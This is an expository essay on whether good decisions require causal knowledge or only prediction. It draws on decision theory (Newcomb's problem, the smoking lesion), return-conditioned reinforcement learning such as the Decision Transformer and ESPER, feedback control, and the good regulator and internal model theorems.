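The first term is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff. For an umbrella, this effect depends on how much rain falls, so evaluating it requires a forecast. The second term is the effect that goes through the outcome, and it includes ∂Y/∂X, the influence of the decision on the rain. This term is zero for umbrellas because they don't affect rain. A rain dance has no direct payoff, so its first term is zero and its value depends entirely on whether dancing causes rain.

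Kleinberg and colleagues apply this to hip and knee replacements among older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it does little good for a patient who will soon die of something else. They trained a statistical model on the insurance records of 65,395 patients and tested it on another 32,695, using 3,305 facts about each patient from before the operation. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with about 24% of the tenth whom the model rated most at risk.

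They estimate that giving those operations to lower-risk patients instead would avoid 10,512 futile ones a year and free $158 million for patients who would benefit. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. The model doesn't need to identify why anyone dies, and its coefficients don't need a causal meaning.

But the researchers needed some causal knowledge to set up the problem. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. They assumed that the operation improves patients' lives, and they checked whether the highest-risk patients might also benefit most from it. In their umbrella example, the person carrying the umbrella likewise knows that it keeps people dry and doesn't cause rain. A forecast is enough when the agent already knows what the action does and is uncertain only about the state of the world.

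The other examples Kleinberg and colleagues give are harder to classify as problems of prediction or causation. One is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, based on a prediction of whether he will commit a crime. Detention changes that likelihood, so the judge needs a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. Records of past releases may not supply it if earlier judges released people for reasons that nobody wrote down. Kleinberg and colleagues also mention that people may change their behaviour when regulators change how they choose whom to monitor. For example, a restaurant owner who works out what triggers a health inspection may fix only that. The forecast then affects what it forecasts, so choosing how to use it depends more on knowing what effects that use will have.

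A forecast also has to cover the outcomes that matter to the decision. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that a system can keep everything it needs to predict future observations and still discard distinctions that matter for choosing an action. For instance, if nobody records a patient's pain, a model could predict every entry in the medical chart without tracking it. That model would be little help in deciding whether to operate when the main reason for surgery is to relieve pain.

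### Asking for the result one wants

Forecasts can also mislead even when the records contain everything the agent needs. Suppose action A always yields a reward of 10, while action B yields 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 5. The records cover thousands of uses of each action, and no hidden factor influences both the choice and the reward. A forecast of B's reward based on these records will therefore be accurate.

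But someone who wants 100 might ask instead what people did in the cases where they got 100. The answer is always B, because A never pays that much. The two questions correspond to different probabilities:

- P(100 | B) = 5%
- P(B | 100) = 100%

Acting on the second figure means choosing B, which averages 5 less than A. The mistake is treating good luck as part of the action. Everyone who got 100 chose B, but looking only at them leaves out the people who chose B and got nothing.

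By 2022, a popular family of AI methods, of which the Decision Transformer is the best known, chose actions by prediction. As *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes, a model learns from records of past behaviour to predict the next action from the current situation and the total reward that eventually followed. Someone then enters the reward they want, and the system takes the action the model predicts. These methods had done well on standard tests, but in most of those tests the same actions always, or nearly always, lead to the same result, so repeating what once led to a high reward will lead to it again.

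Paster and colleagues built a small gambling game to show what happens otherwise. One action always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the records contain equal numbers of all three actions, then two-thirds of the cases that paid exactly 1 came from the safe action and one-third from that gamble. A system that asks for 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average reward is

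2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

So this system fails even though it could have obtained its target reward with certainty, and no amount of more data of the same kind would help.

They also prove that such a system can reliably reach a requested goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no information about how chance events turned out, beyond what the actions already give. The request for 100 fails this condition because B pays off 5% of the time overall, but always paid off in the cases where someone got 100.

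Their remedy, ESPER, sorts past cases into groups so that knowing a case's group doesn't help predict the chance events in it. It then labels each case with its group's average reward and trains the model on those labels, so the target becomes an average reward. In the example with A and B, the groups could be the two actions, with averages of 10 and 5. Nobody could ask for 100 any more, and asking for 10 would select A.

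Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, which estimates the value of each action. They tested the methods on the gambling game, on Connect Four against an opponent that moves partly at random, and on the puzzle game 2048. The highest possible average score in each game is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
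| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over only three training runs, and the researchers chose the tasks to expose the problem. But the gambling result is what the theory predicts, and in all three tasks the system did better when its target was an average instead of a lucky result.

The same problem had come up earlier in *control as inference*, an approach that treats choosing an action as drawing conclusions from evidence. Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial describes adding an imaginary "success" event to the model, with a probability that rises exponentially with reward, and then computing which actions are likely given success. If A's reward counts as 1 and B's prize as 10, conditioning on success favours B by about 400 to 1, because even a 5% chance of e¹⁰ far outweighs e¹. Levine's remedy keeps the odds of the gamble at their true values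 and lets only the choice of action vary, which favours A by about 1.6 to 1.

In 2021 Pedro Ortega and colleagues described a related error, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose a model has been trained on the first city's records to imitate patients' choices and predict their outcomes. It picks the drug for a new patient without any information about whether he is robust. If it then treats this choice as evidence, as it would a patient's own choice, it will infer that he is probably robust, since 80% of the people who took the drug were, and predict a 60% chance of recovery. But the model's choice did not depend on his health, so he is still as likely to be frail as robust, and his actual chance of recovery is 45%. Ortega and colleagues proposed treating the model's own actions as interventions, so that it updates its estimate of the patient's health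 based on what happens after the choice, not on the choice itself.

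## Whether forecasts about one's own choices are enough

The health officer's forecasts misled her because they described people who had chosen the drug for themselves. Some philosophers would say she needed a better forecast, not knowledge of causes. She should have asked how likely recovery is given that she orders everybody to take the drug, and given everything else she knows. Her order goes to robust and frail patients alike, so it carries no information about who is robust. The answer is therefore 45%, which is the recovery rate that would actually follow. If this works in general, an agent can choose well using only the probabilities of outcomes conditional on its own choices.

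### Two ways to value an action

*Evidential decision theory* turns this idea into a rule. Richard Jeffrey gave its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The value of an action A is

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) · u(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, u(O) is how much the agent values each one, and P is the agent's own probability, given everything it knows when it chooses.

*Causal decision theory*, which Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis and others developed from the late 1970s, first separates out whatever the action can't affect. Let K stand for one complete hypothesis about that, including how the outcome would depend on what the agent does. Then

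U(A) = Σ P(K) · Σ P(O | A, K) · u(O)

where the first sum runs over the hypotheses and the second over the outcomes. Cartwright's test for effective strategies has the same shape. Every action gets the same weights, P(K). If we write out the evidential formula in the same way, its weights are P(K | A), so an action can score well just because taking it would be good news about K.

The two rules agree whenever the agent's choice carries no information about K. But only the causal rule requires the agent to separate facts its choice can affect from facts it can't, which requires causal beliefs.

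### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented a case in which the rules disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player sees a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed what she will do, and he put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take it alone. He is right 99% of the time, whichever choice players make.

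The evidential values are:

- Taking one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000
- Taking both: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000

So an evidential decision theorist takes one box. She would do the same with a much worse predictor, because she expects more money from taking one box whenever he is right more than 50.05% of the time.

A causal decision theorist reasons that the money is either already in the box or not. If p is her probability that it is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. To find p, she has to estimate the probability q that she would take one box, which gives p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q).

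| Her prior probability of taking one box | Probability of the million | Causal value of one box | Causal value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 100% | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

The prior greatly affects the values but not the choice, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in every row. The two evidential values are at opposite corners of the table. Here, an action's evidential value is what a causal decision theorist would calculate for it if she had been certain all along that she would take it.

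### The smoking lesion

Unlike Newcomb's predictor, common causes are widespread in real life, and they seem to make the evidential rule recommend bad choices. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a lesion causes both cancer and a craving for cigarettes. One person in five has the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 60% get cancer and 80% have the craving. Of those without it, none get cancer and 20% have the craving. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90% of people with the craving smoke, and 10% of people without the craving do.

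On these figures, about 25% of smokers get cancer, compared with about 5% of non-smokers. Someone who enjoyed smoking a little and put those two numbers into the evidential formula would quit and gain nothing by it.

According to the *tickle defence*, she also knows whether she has the craving, because she can feel it (the "tickle"). Half of the people with the craving have the lesion, whether they smoke or not, so their risk is 30% either way. For people without the craving, it is about 3.5% either way. Once she takes her own craving into account, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, and the evidential rule lets her smoke. Ellery Eells generalised the defence in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), arguing that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, so if she knows those, her choice is no further evidence of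 the cause.

This defence depends on people knowing their own minds, and on the lesion affecting the choice only through the craving. Suppose the lesion also weakens self-control, so that among people with the craving, 95% of those with the lesion smoke and 85% of those without it do. The risk among people with the craving is then 32% for smokers and 15% for non-smokers, and someone following the evidential rule would again abstain for no benefit. The defence also does not help with Newcomb's problem, where the predictor is by stipulation 99% accurate even given everything the player knows about herself.

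### Ahmed's case against causal beliefs

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that rational choice does not require causal beliefs. He thinks the evidential and causal rules agree in realistic cases, such as medical ones, once the agent has taken all her evidence into account. Where they disagree, he thinks the evidential rule is at least as good, and he describes cases in which the causal rule looks much worse.

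In one of them, an agent who is certain that the world is deterministic must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 pays more whether P is true or false, and she can't affect the past, so the causal rule favours Bet 1. But she can know before she chooses that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses a dollar, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar.

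A causal decision theorist could reply that two of the four cells are impossible and ignore them. This gives the right answer, but only because she lets her choice rule out some pasts, which is close to what evidential decision theorists do. She could instead insist on Bet 1 and say that the setup punishes rational people. Lewis made a similar argument about Newcomb's problem in 1981. People who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both. Lewis argued that the second group never had a chance at the million, because the predictor had decided to reward irrationality.

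Another reply, more relevant to steering, is about how an agent estimates P(O | A), which the evidential rule requires. The officer arrived at 45% because she knew that her order didn't depend on anybody's health, which is knowledge about what caused her action. Ahmed's defender can answer that this concerns how she learned the number, not how she used it, and that she could have learned it without thinking about causes, by issuing the same order in a hundred cities and counting the recoveries.

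That answer seems right, but by then she would have knowledge of effects. In ordinary cases like hers, Ahmed's argument removes the concept of a cause from her reasoning but leaves the information about effects. Newcomb's problem is an exception. The one-boxer's figures, $990,000 and $11,000, are not the effects of her two actions, since nothing she does puts money in the box. She still gets rich, knowing only the predictor's record. But an agent can do this only where something already tracks its choices, and most outcomes people want to steer don't track their choices.

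### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

Both rules require an agent to assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between, but Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that an agent can't do this while it is still deciding. One argument for their view uses bets. We can usually find out how likely someone thinks an event is by seeing what odds she would accept on it. But if she is offered a bet that she will order tea, she can win it by ordering tea. The odds she accepts then show how much she minds drinking tea, not how likely she thought she was to order it.

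In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek defended the view that people can assign probabilities to their own choices while still deciding. It is hard to believe that they have no such probabilities. Someone who is still deciding where to go on holiday may be quite sure that she won't choose Antarctica. A bet meant to measure such a probability can also change it.

If Spohn and Levi are right, an evidential decision theorist can't define P(O | A) in the usual way, as P(O and A) divided by P(A), because P(A) doesn't exist. She can treat conditional probabilities as basic, as many philosophers do for other reasons. The problem is worse for causal decision theorists, because they need P(K), which in Newcomb's problem came from the agent's prior about herself. P(K) made no difference to the choice there, but it does in a case that Gibbard and Harper described in 1978.

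A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo. Death, who predicts his choice with 99% accuracy, is already waiting in the city he predicted. If the man is 80% sure that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that Death is there is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 79.4%, so Damascus is the better choice under the causal rule. But as he becomes confident that he will go to Damascus, Aleppo becomes the better choice. Under the evidential rule, his chance of survival is 1% in either city, which doesn't help him choose but stays the same as he deliberates.

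### Defining causes by choices

While Ahmed wants to do without causes, Huw Price wants to explain what they are, starting from the agent's point of view. In *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), he and Peter Menzies proposed that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. Bringing about A is effective if it raises the probability of B, as measured by *agent probabilities*, which treat A as a free act with no prior causes. If someone's smoking is a free act in this sense, it is no evidence that she has the lesion, so the misleading correlation disappears and smoking doesn't count as a cause of cancer.

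The obvious objection is that "bringing about" is already a causal notion. Menzies and Price reply that people learn what it is to act by acting, much as they learn what red is by seeing it, before they have any general idea of causes. Their account must also cover causes that nobody can control, such as the movement of continental plates that sets off an earthquake. They argue that such cases resemble others that people can control, for instance in a laboratory model. The philosopher David Papineau instead starts with a theory of what causation is, which is meant to explain both why causal inference works and how causation relates to rational action.

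Whether or not Price's theory of causation is correct, it doesn't make the agent's job easier. To know the agent probabilities for smoking, she has to know how often cancer would follow if people smoked for no prior reason, which is the same quantity as P(cancer | do(smoking)).

Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, try to define causes from simpler materials. They start with the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, which contains acts, consequences and states of the world. A state, together with an act, fixes the consequence. For a smoker who may quit or continue, and who may or may not get cancer, there are four states:

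| State | If she continues | If she quits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She stays healthy | She stays healthy |
| 2 | She gets cancer | She gets cancer |
| 3 | She gets cancer | She stays healthy |
| 4 | She stays healthy | She gets cancer |

A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state the agent considers possible, it has the same value whatever she decides. If she rules out states 3 and 4, cancer is unresponsive to her decision, and her smoking is not a cause of it. If she thinks either state is possible, her smoking is a cause of cancer.

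They extend this to causes that nobody chooses directly. Suppose a doctor decides whether to recommend a treatment, and the patient then takes it or doesn't, and is cured or not. If the recommendation can affect the cure only by changing whether the patient takes the treatment, then taking it is a cause of the cure with respect to the doctor's decision. In general, the causes of x with respect to a decision are a smallest set of variables such that x can't vary with the decision while those variables stay the same. Whether something is a cause can therefore depend on which decisions are considered. Someone might believe that sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to changing a person's chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to surgery at birth.

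Under this definition, a choice can be a cause of an outcome even if the outcome's probability is the same conditional on each option. For example, a woman bets on heads or tails, and then someone who doesn't know her bet tosses a fair coin. Her chance of winning is one half whichever she picks. But however the coin lands, one bet would win and the other would lose, so winning is responsive to her bet, and her bet is a cause of it.

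The causal knowledge here is in the table of states. Each row lists what would happen under each act, although only one act will ever take place, so the table contains counterfactual knowledge as well as knowledge of effects. Heckerman and Shachter acknowledge that they assume people can easily answer questions about what would happen under each act, and report that decision makers are comfortable doing so, though this doesn't show that their answers are right. They also say that a diagram of ordinary conditional probabilities is adequate for making a decision if it includes that decision, and that one needs their stricter kind of diagram only for counterfactual reasoning.

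The economist Pablo Schenone (2018) also extends Savage. He lets a decision maker choose interventions on some variables before she bets on the others, and gives conditions under which her choices reveal a causal graph. An observer can then infer her causal beliefs without asking her about causes. But her options already include interventions, and it isn't always clear which real actions count as interventions. Heckerman and Shachter imagine giving a man a large sum of stolen money and telling him where it came from. This makes him rich, but if he has a conscience it also affects his happiness directly, so it isn't an intervention on his wealth alone. To tell whether an action intervenes on only one variable, we need to know what else it causes.

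To count as an intervention on a treatment, an action presumably has to change who gets the treatment without changing how the outcome depends on it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that no rule for matching actions to interventions can avoid circularity and also meet a set of natural requirements. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi faces the same problem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), where he shows how to recover a model of the environment from a competent agent's choices. To call that model causal, he has to also assume that choosing an action amounts to intervening, at least approximately.

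### Interventions as conditional probabilities

Philosophers have long tried to analyse causes as events that change the probabilities of their effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) surveys the main attempts. Some recent work tries more specifically to turn P(y | do(x)) into an ordinary conditional probability.

The philosopher Franz Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that someone who learns that X has been set to x learns more than that X equals x. She should condition on all of it. His formula holds the background factors U fixed at each of their possible values and then averages:

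P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(u) · P(y | x, u)

He concludes that one version of causal decision theory is just evidential decision theory for an agent that uses its total evidence, which often includes the fact that it alone brought about the act. He also says the formula needs no causal graph, only a division of the variables into background factors and the rest.

That division is already causal, since a background factor is one that nothing else in the model influences. A more serious problem is that in the models Huber uses, the background factors determine everything, including who smokes. If a person's background factors make her abstain, the probability that she smokes given u is zero, so the usual definition of P(cancer | she smokes, u) divides by zero. Huber notes that such gaps can arise and that one can always consult the causal model to fill them, but this requires the agent to have the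 model.

*Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) avoids this by adding variables. Each ordinary variable gets a hidden partner that records how it would respond to its causes. In the lesion example, these partners sort people by when they would smoke. If a person's response to having the craving is independent of her response to not having it, then 81% of people would smoke only with the craving, 9% would smoke in any case, 9% would never smoke, and 1% would smoke only without the craving. Now compare three ordinary conditional probabilities:

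- P(cancer | smokes) = 25%
- P(cancer | would smoke in any case) = 12%
- P(cancer | would never smoke) = 12%

The second and third figures are equal because these dispositions are independent of the lesion, and they correctly show that smoking is harmless. The paper proves that conditioning on events of this kind gives the same answers as intervening, as long as the hidden partners are independent of the other background factors and the model has no loops. So an intervention can be expressed as a conditional probability. But a record of who smoked and who fell ill doesn't include people's dispositions or show that they are independent of the lesion, and anyone who knows those things already knows the mechanism.

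Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, start with the causal graph and a table for each variable, giving its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes' values. They assume that a variable's responses to different combinations are independent of each other. With that assumption, multiplying and adding table entries gives a single answer to every question about interventions, including many counterfactual ones.

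In the drug trial described earlier, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated. The share of patients who would recover only if treated could be anything from 0 to 50%. Under Galhotra and Halpern's assumption, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. They defend the assumption for cases where we can observe everything that directly influences the outcome. It fails if patients differ in some hidden way that affects how they respond both with and without the drug, and in medicine they usually do. Their method can make an experiment unnecessary, but its answers depend on the graph and the assumption as well as the frequencies.

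Reasoning about causes is at least no harder as a matter of computation. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?*, prove that one can translate any problem of working out what follows from a set of causal and probabilistic statements into a purely probabilistic problem, without making it substantially harder. One of their examples supposes that smoking affects cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that hidden factors such as a person's genes may affect smoking and cancer but don't directly affect tar. Then

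P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(t | smoking) · Σ P(s) · P(cancer | s, t)

where t runs over amounts of tar and s over smoking and not smoking. Everything on the right comes from records of what people did. The two suppositions about tar don't, and without them the formula has no justification.

The most ambitious claim comes from Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni, Benjamin Levinstein and Bruce Rushing, whose *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation* Nayebi lists as a forthcoming manuscript. In the abstract of a talk, *A Bayesian Reduction of Causation in Causal Models*, Mohseni (2025) announces a general reduction of statements about interventions to statements about probabilities, and disputes the claim by Bareinboim and colleagues to have proved that this is impossible. Mohseni also promises a counterpart to a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti showed that if someone thinks the order of a long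 series of coin tosses makes no difference to its probability, her beliefs are exactly those of a person who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, though she never has to mention the bias. Similarly, an agent with suitable beliefs about what it would observe might never have to mention a cause.

The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. Nayebi describes the reduction as one to probabilities over an enriched set of variables. Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem shows that probabilities over the original variables don't determine what interventions would do, but it leaves open whether probabilities over a larger set could. If the larger set includes who set which variables, an agent with the right probabilities over it already knows the effects of setting them.

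## Control by feedback, and whether a good controller must contain a model

An agent that can watch the result of each action and correct it can manage with very little knowledge. Suppose a heating and cooling unit has a dial that goes above and below zero, and a simple controller turns the dial once an hour to bring a room to its target temperature. Let y be the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, u the dial setting, b the number of degrees that each notch adds, and d the effect of everything else, such as the weather:

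y = bu + d

The controller doesn't know d. It reads y every hour and turns the dial against the error, by an amount that depends on a fixed number k:

u(next) = u − ky

If b = 2, k = 0.25 and d = 10, and the dial starts at zero, the room starts 10 degrees too warm. The controller turns the dial to −2.5, which leaves an error of 5 degrees, and then to −3.75, which leaves 2.5. The error halves every hour, and the dial approaches −5, the setting that cancels d. But if the unit is wired backwards, so that b = −2, the same rule produces errors of 10, 15 and 22.5 degrees.

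Combining the two equations shows why. As long as d stays the same,

y(next) = (1 − bk) · y

so the error shrinks if bk is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.25, any b between 0 and 8 will do. If b were 10, the controller would turn the dial the right way but much too far, and the error would change sign and grow by half every hour. The rule therefore relies on the sign of one effect and an upper limit on its size. It doesn't rely on a weather forecast or on any idea of why the room is warm. Whoever chose k and the minus sign had to know roughly what the dial does, while the controller, like the doctor with the printed table, only acts accordingly.

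### Finding out which way the dial works

In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that a smooth controller can stabilise every system of a certain simple kind without even knowing which way its input pushes the system. *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts that the control theorist Stephen Morse had conjectured this was impossible.

*An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) gives Nussbaum's controller for the simplest case, in which the dial sets how fast the error changes, so that dy/dt = bu:

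u = ζ² cos(ζ) · y, with dζ/dt = y²

Here ζ is the running total of the squared error, so it grows only while there is an error. As ζ grows, the factor ζ² cos(ζ) swings between positive and negative values, and each swing is larger than the last. If the controller is pushing the wrong way, the error increases, so ζ grows faster and the factor soon changes sign. Once the controller is pushing the right way, the error can shrink to zero, and ζ then stops growing.

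This works for either sign of b. If the counter starts at zero and the error at y₀, the two equations imply that

y² = y₀² + 2b · ∫ s² cos(s) ds

where the integral runs from 0 to ζ. The integral swings ever further in both directions as ζ grows, so sooner or later the right-hand side reaches zero.

The error can grow large before this method removes it. If the error starts at 1 and b is 1, the error rises to about 1.4 before it disappears. If b is −1, the error first falls to about 0.26, but the counter keeps going, the factor changes sign, and the error climbs to about 6.4 before the next reversal brings it down to zero. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) describes the same problem for aircraft, which drift away from the desired path until the controller reverses direction. The method also assumes that b isn't zero and that the designer has chosen the right kind of equation.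 Georgiou and Smith showed that the controller isn't robust when the real system contains fast dynamics that the equation leaves out.

Once the error has gone, the factor has the sign that suits b, so an observer could infer the direction of the effect from that sign. Nussbaum's controller starts without this causal knowledge and acquires it, at least in the sense that its behavior comes to fit that direction.

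### Learning effects by trial

Reinforcement learning extends this to agents with many possible actions. A *model-free* method doesn't learn the *transition function*, which is the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. The best-known example, Q-learning, stores one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can afterwards. After each step, the agent corrects the estimate:

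Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. These corrections pass information about a distant reward back to earlier states, one step at a time.

If there is only one decision, Q is a kind of running average of past results. In the city where robust patients were more likely to take a harmful drug, an agent that assigned the drug by tossing a coin would be running a randomised trial, so its averages would approach the true rates of 45% with the drug and 55% without. It would learn that the drug is harmful without any information about robustness.

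In practice, such an agent usually takes the action with the best estimate and picks at random in, say, one case out of ten. This still avoids confounding, because its choice depends on earlier results and not on anything hidden about the present patient.

Learning by trial can also harm patients. To tell a 45% recovery rate from a 55% one with reasonable confidence, the agent needs about 200 patients in each group, and about 20 fewer of those on the drug will recover than would have without it. The number of trials needed rises steeply when many actions come before the result. If an agent must make 20 choices between two options, and only one sequence earns a reward, random trial finds that sequence about once in a million attempts. The agent also stores only how much reward follows each action, not where the action leads, so it has to relearn most of the stored numbers when its goal changes.

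### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper called *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If its title were true, the dial controller and the Q-learning agent would have to be models of the systems they control.

The theorem itself concerns three variables. S is the state of the system, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R jointly determine. A regulator is good if it makes the *entropy* of Z as small as possible. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

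H(Z) = Σ P(z) · log₂(1 / P(z))

It is zero if the outcome is always the same, and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

Suppose half of all days are hot and half are cold, and a room is comfortable if it is cooled on hot days and heated on cold ones. If a regulator always heats on cold days but tosses a coin on hot days to decide whether to cool, the room is comfortable 75% of the time and too hot 25%, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If it cools on every hot day, the room is always comfortable and the entropy is zero. More generally, if a regulator's responses to the same state lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the response that leads to the outcome that is more common overall. So in the best regulators, every response to a given state produces the same outcome.

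A regulator could still respond differently to the same state without regulating any worse. If opening a window worked as well as cooling on hot days, the regulator could alternate between them. Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity and consider only the simplest of the best regulators. They prove that such a regulator gives one fixed response to each state of the system, so R is a function of S, and they call it a model of the system.

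However, a function can ignore its input. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Imran Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that every putt goes in the hole. The simplest regulator always holds the putter at the same angle, say 63 degrees. This angle is a function of the hole's position but contains no information about it. Thobani also points out that the proof shows only that some best regulator has this form, not that every good one does. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, because a regulator that reliably kept the room at 60°C would score perfectly.

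### When a regulator has to store a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) says the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He repairs the theorem by changing the set-up so that the regulator must contain something worth calling a model. To illustrate his steps, suppose a nurse reads a patient's test results during the day, and a doctor decides at night whether to give an antibiotic.

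Conant and Ashby assumed that the regulator has direct access to the system's state. Wentworth gives it only evidence about the state, here the test results. If the results settle whether the patient has a bacterial infection, the simplest optimal rule prescribes the same treatment for all results that imply the same diagnosis, so the hospital behaves as if it first diagnosed the patient and then chose a treatment.

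He next replaces low entropy with expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes, and allows the evidence to leave some doubt. The results now affect the best decision only through the *posterior*, the probability of infection given those results. If two patients have different results but are both 70% likely to be infected, the hospital faces the same decision for both, and treating them differently would add needless complexity.

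Even after these changes, the hospital staff could follow a long table that goes straight from test results to prescriptions, without anyone working out a probability. To rule this out, Wentworth splits the information into two rounds and makes the regulator remember the first. The nurse has to leave a note before anyone knows which antibiotic will be in stock, and the doctor sees only the note and the stock.

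If the stock never changed, the note would only need to say "treat" or "don't treat". But suppose the night's antibiotic could be a mild one worth giving if the chance of infection is above 10%, a harsh one worth giving only above 65%, or anything in between. Then a patient with a 60% chance and one with a 70% chance need different notes, because the doctor should give the harsh antibiotic only to the second. With enough variety in the possible thresholds, any two different probabilities need different notes. If the note must also be as short as possible, patients with the same probability must get the same note, so the note encodes exactly the posterior.

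This is a real result about what a regulator stores, but it depends on several conditions:

- The decisions have to be optimal. A nurse who rounded to the nearest 10% would do nearly as well, and her notes would contain less.
- Information has to arrive in stages, so that the regulator must carry some of it forward.
- Storage has to be scarce. Otherwise the nurse could leave a copy of all the test results, which contains the posterior only in the sense that someone could compute it.
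- Later information has to pose enough different problems to make every difference in the posterior matter.

The note describes the patient's condition, not what antibiotics do. The doctor's thresholds already assume that knowledge. But Wentworth's S can stand for anything unknown, including whether this patient's bacteria resist the drug. If the tests reveal that, the note has to include it, and it is a fact about the effect of an action. So the argument can force a regulator to store causal facts, provided that those facts vary from case to case and its evidence bears on them. (Later theorems about agents that adapt to changes or pursue many goals also use variety to force knowledge out of good performance.)

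### The internal model principle

Control theorists developed a more rigorous relative of Conant and Ashby's theorem in the 1970s, known as the *internal model principle*. The dial controller shows the idea. It removes the error completely if d is constant. But suppose the weather warms the room by one extra degree every hour. With b = 2 and k = 0.25, the error now follows

y(next) = 0.5y + 1

and settles at 2 degrees. The controller always lags behind, because it turns the dial only in response to an error.

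A second stored number, v, solves this. The controller adds v to the dial setting every hour and adjusts v itself by a small multiple of the error:

u(next) = u − 0.25y + v

v(next) = v − 0.05y

The error now goes to zero, and v settles at −0.5. The controller then keeps turning the dial down half a notch an hour with no error, exactly matching the warming weather. This internal process, which runs in step with the disturbance, is a model in the principle's sense.

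Thobani examines a general version that W. M. Wonham published in 2018. It divides the world into a source of disturbances (the weather), the thing to be controlled (the room) and the controller, and it makes four assumptions:

1. The state of the disturbance determines the states of the controller and the room.
2. Anyone who saw the controller's whole sequence of states during perfect control could work out how the disturbance started.
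3. Control is perfect, at least eventually.
4. While control is perfect, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

It follows that each disturbance state has its own controller state, and that when the disturbance changes state, the controller moves to the corresponding one. If two different disturbance states shared a controller state, then by the fourth assumption the controller would pass through the same states in both cases forever. Nobody could tell from those states which disturbance state was present, which contradicts the second assumption.

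These assumptions already contain much of the conclusion. The second, for example, requires the controller's states to carry information about the disturbance. Thobani mainly objects that the resulting notion of a model is too permissive. In his example, the controller is a bicycle's front suspension spring and the disturbance is the ground under the wheel. The length of the spring corresponds exactly to the height of the ground. If the ground gradually levels out in a regular way, the bicycle meets all four assumptions, and the spring counts as an internal model of the terrain. But the spring only reacts to the ground beneath it at each moment, and nobody could take it off the bicycle and use it to simulate the terrain ahead.

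One could require the controller to be cut off from the disturbance while control is perfect. Thobani replies with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. No later wave touches the rock. The rock's radioactive decay serves as a clock, so one can define a state of the rock as "on the beach at an even time or on the seabed at an odd time". The rock is in that state exactly when a wave is high, but only because someone who already knew the pattern of the waves grouped the rock's states to fit it.

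Thobani concludes that a real model must make predictions that represent something in the target system, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. He suggests that the model may also have to run without outside input. The spring and the rock don't meet these standards, but the improved dial controller arguably has a small model. It uses v to set the dial, and if its thermometer got stuck at zero error, it would still keep the room at the right temperature for as long as the weather kept warming at the same rate.

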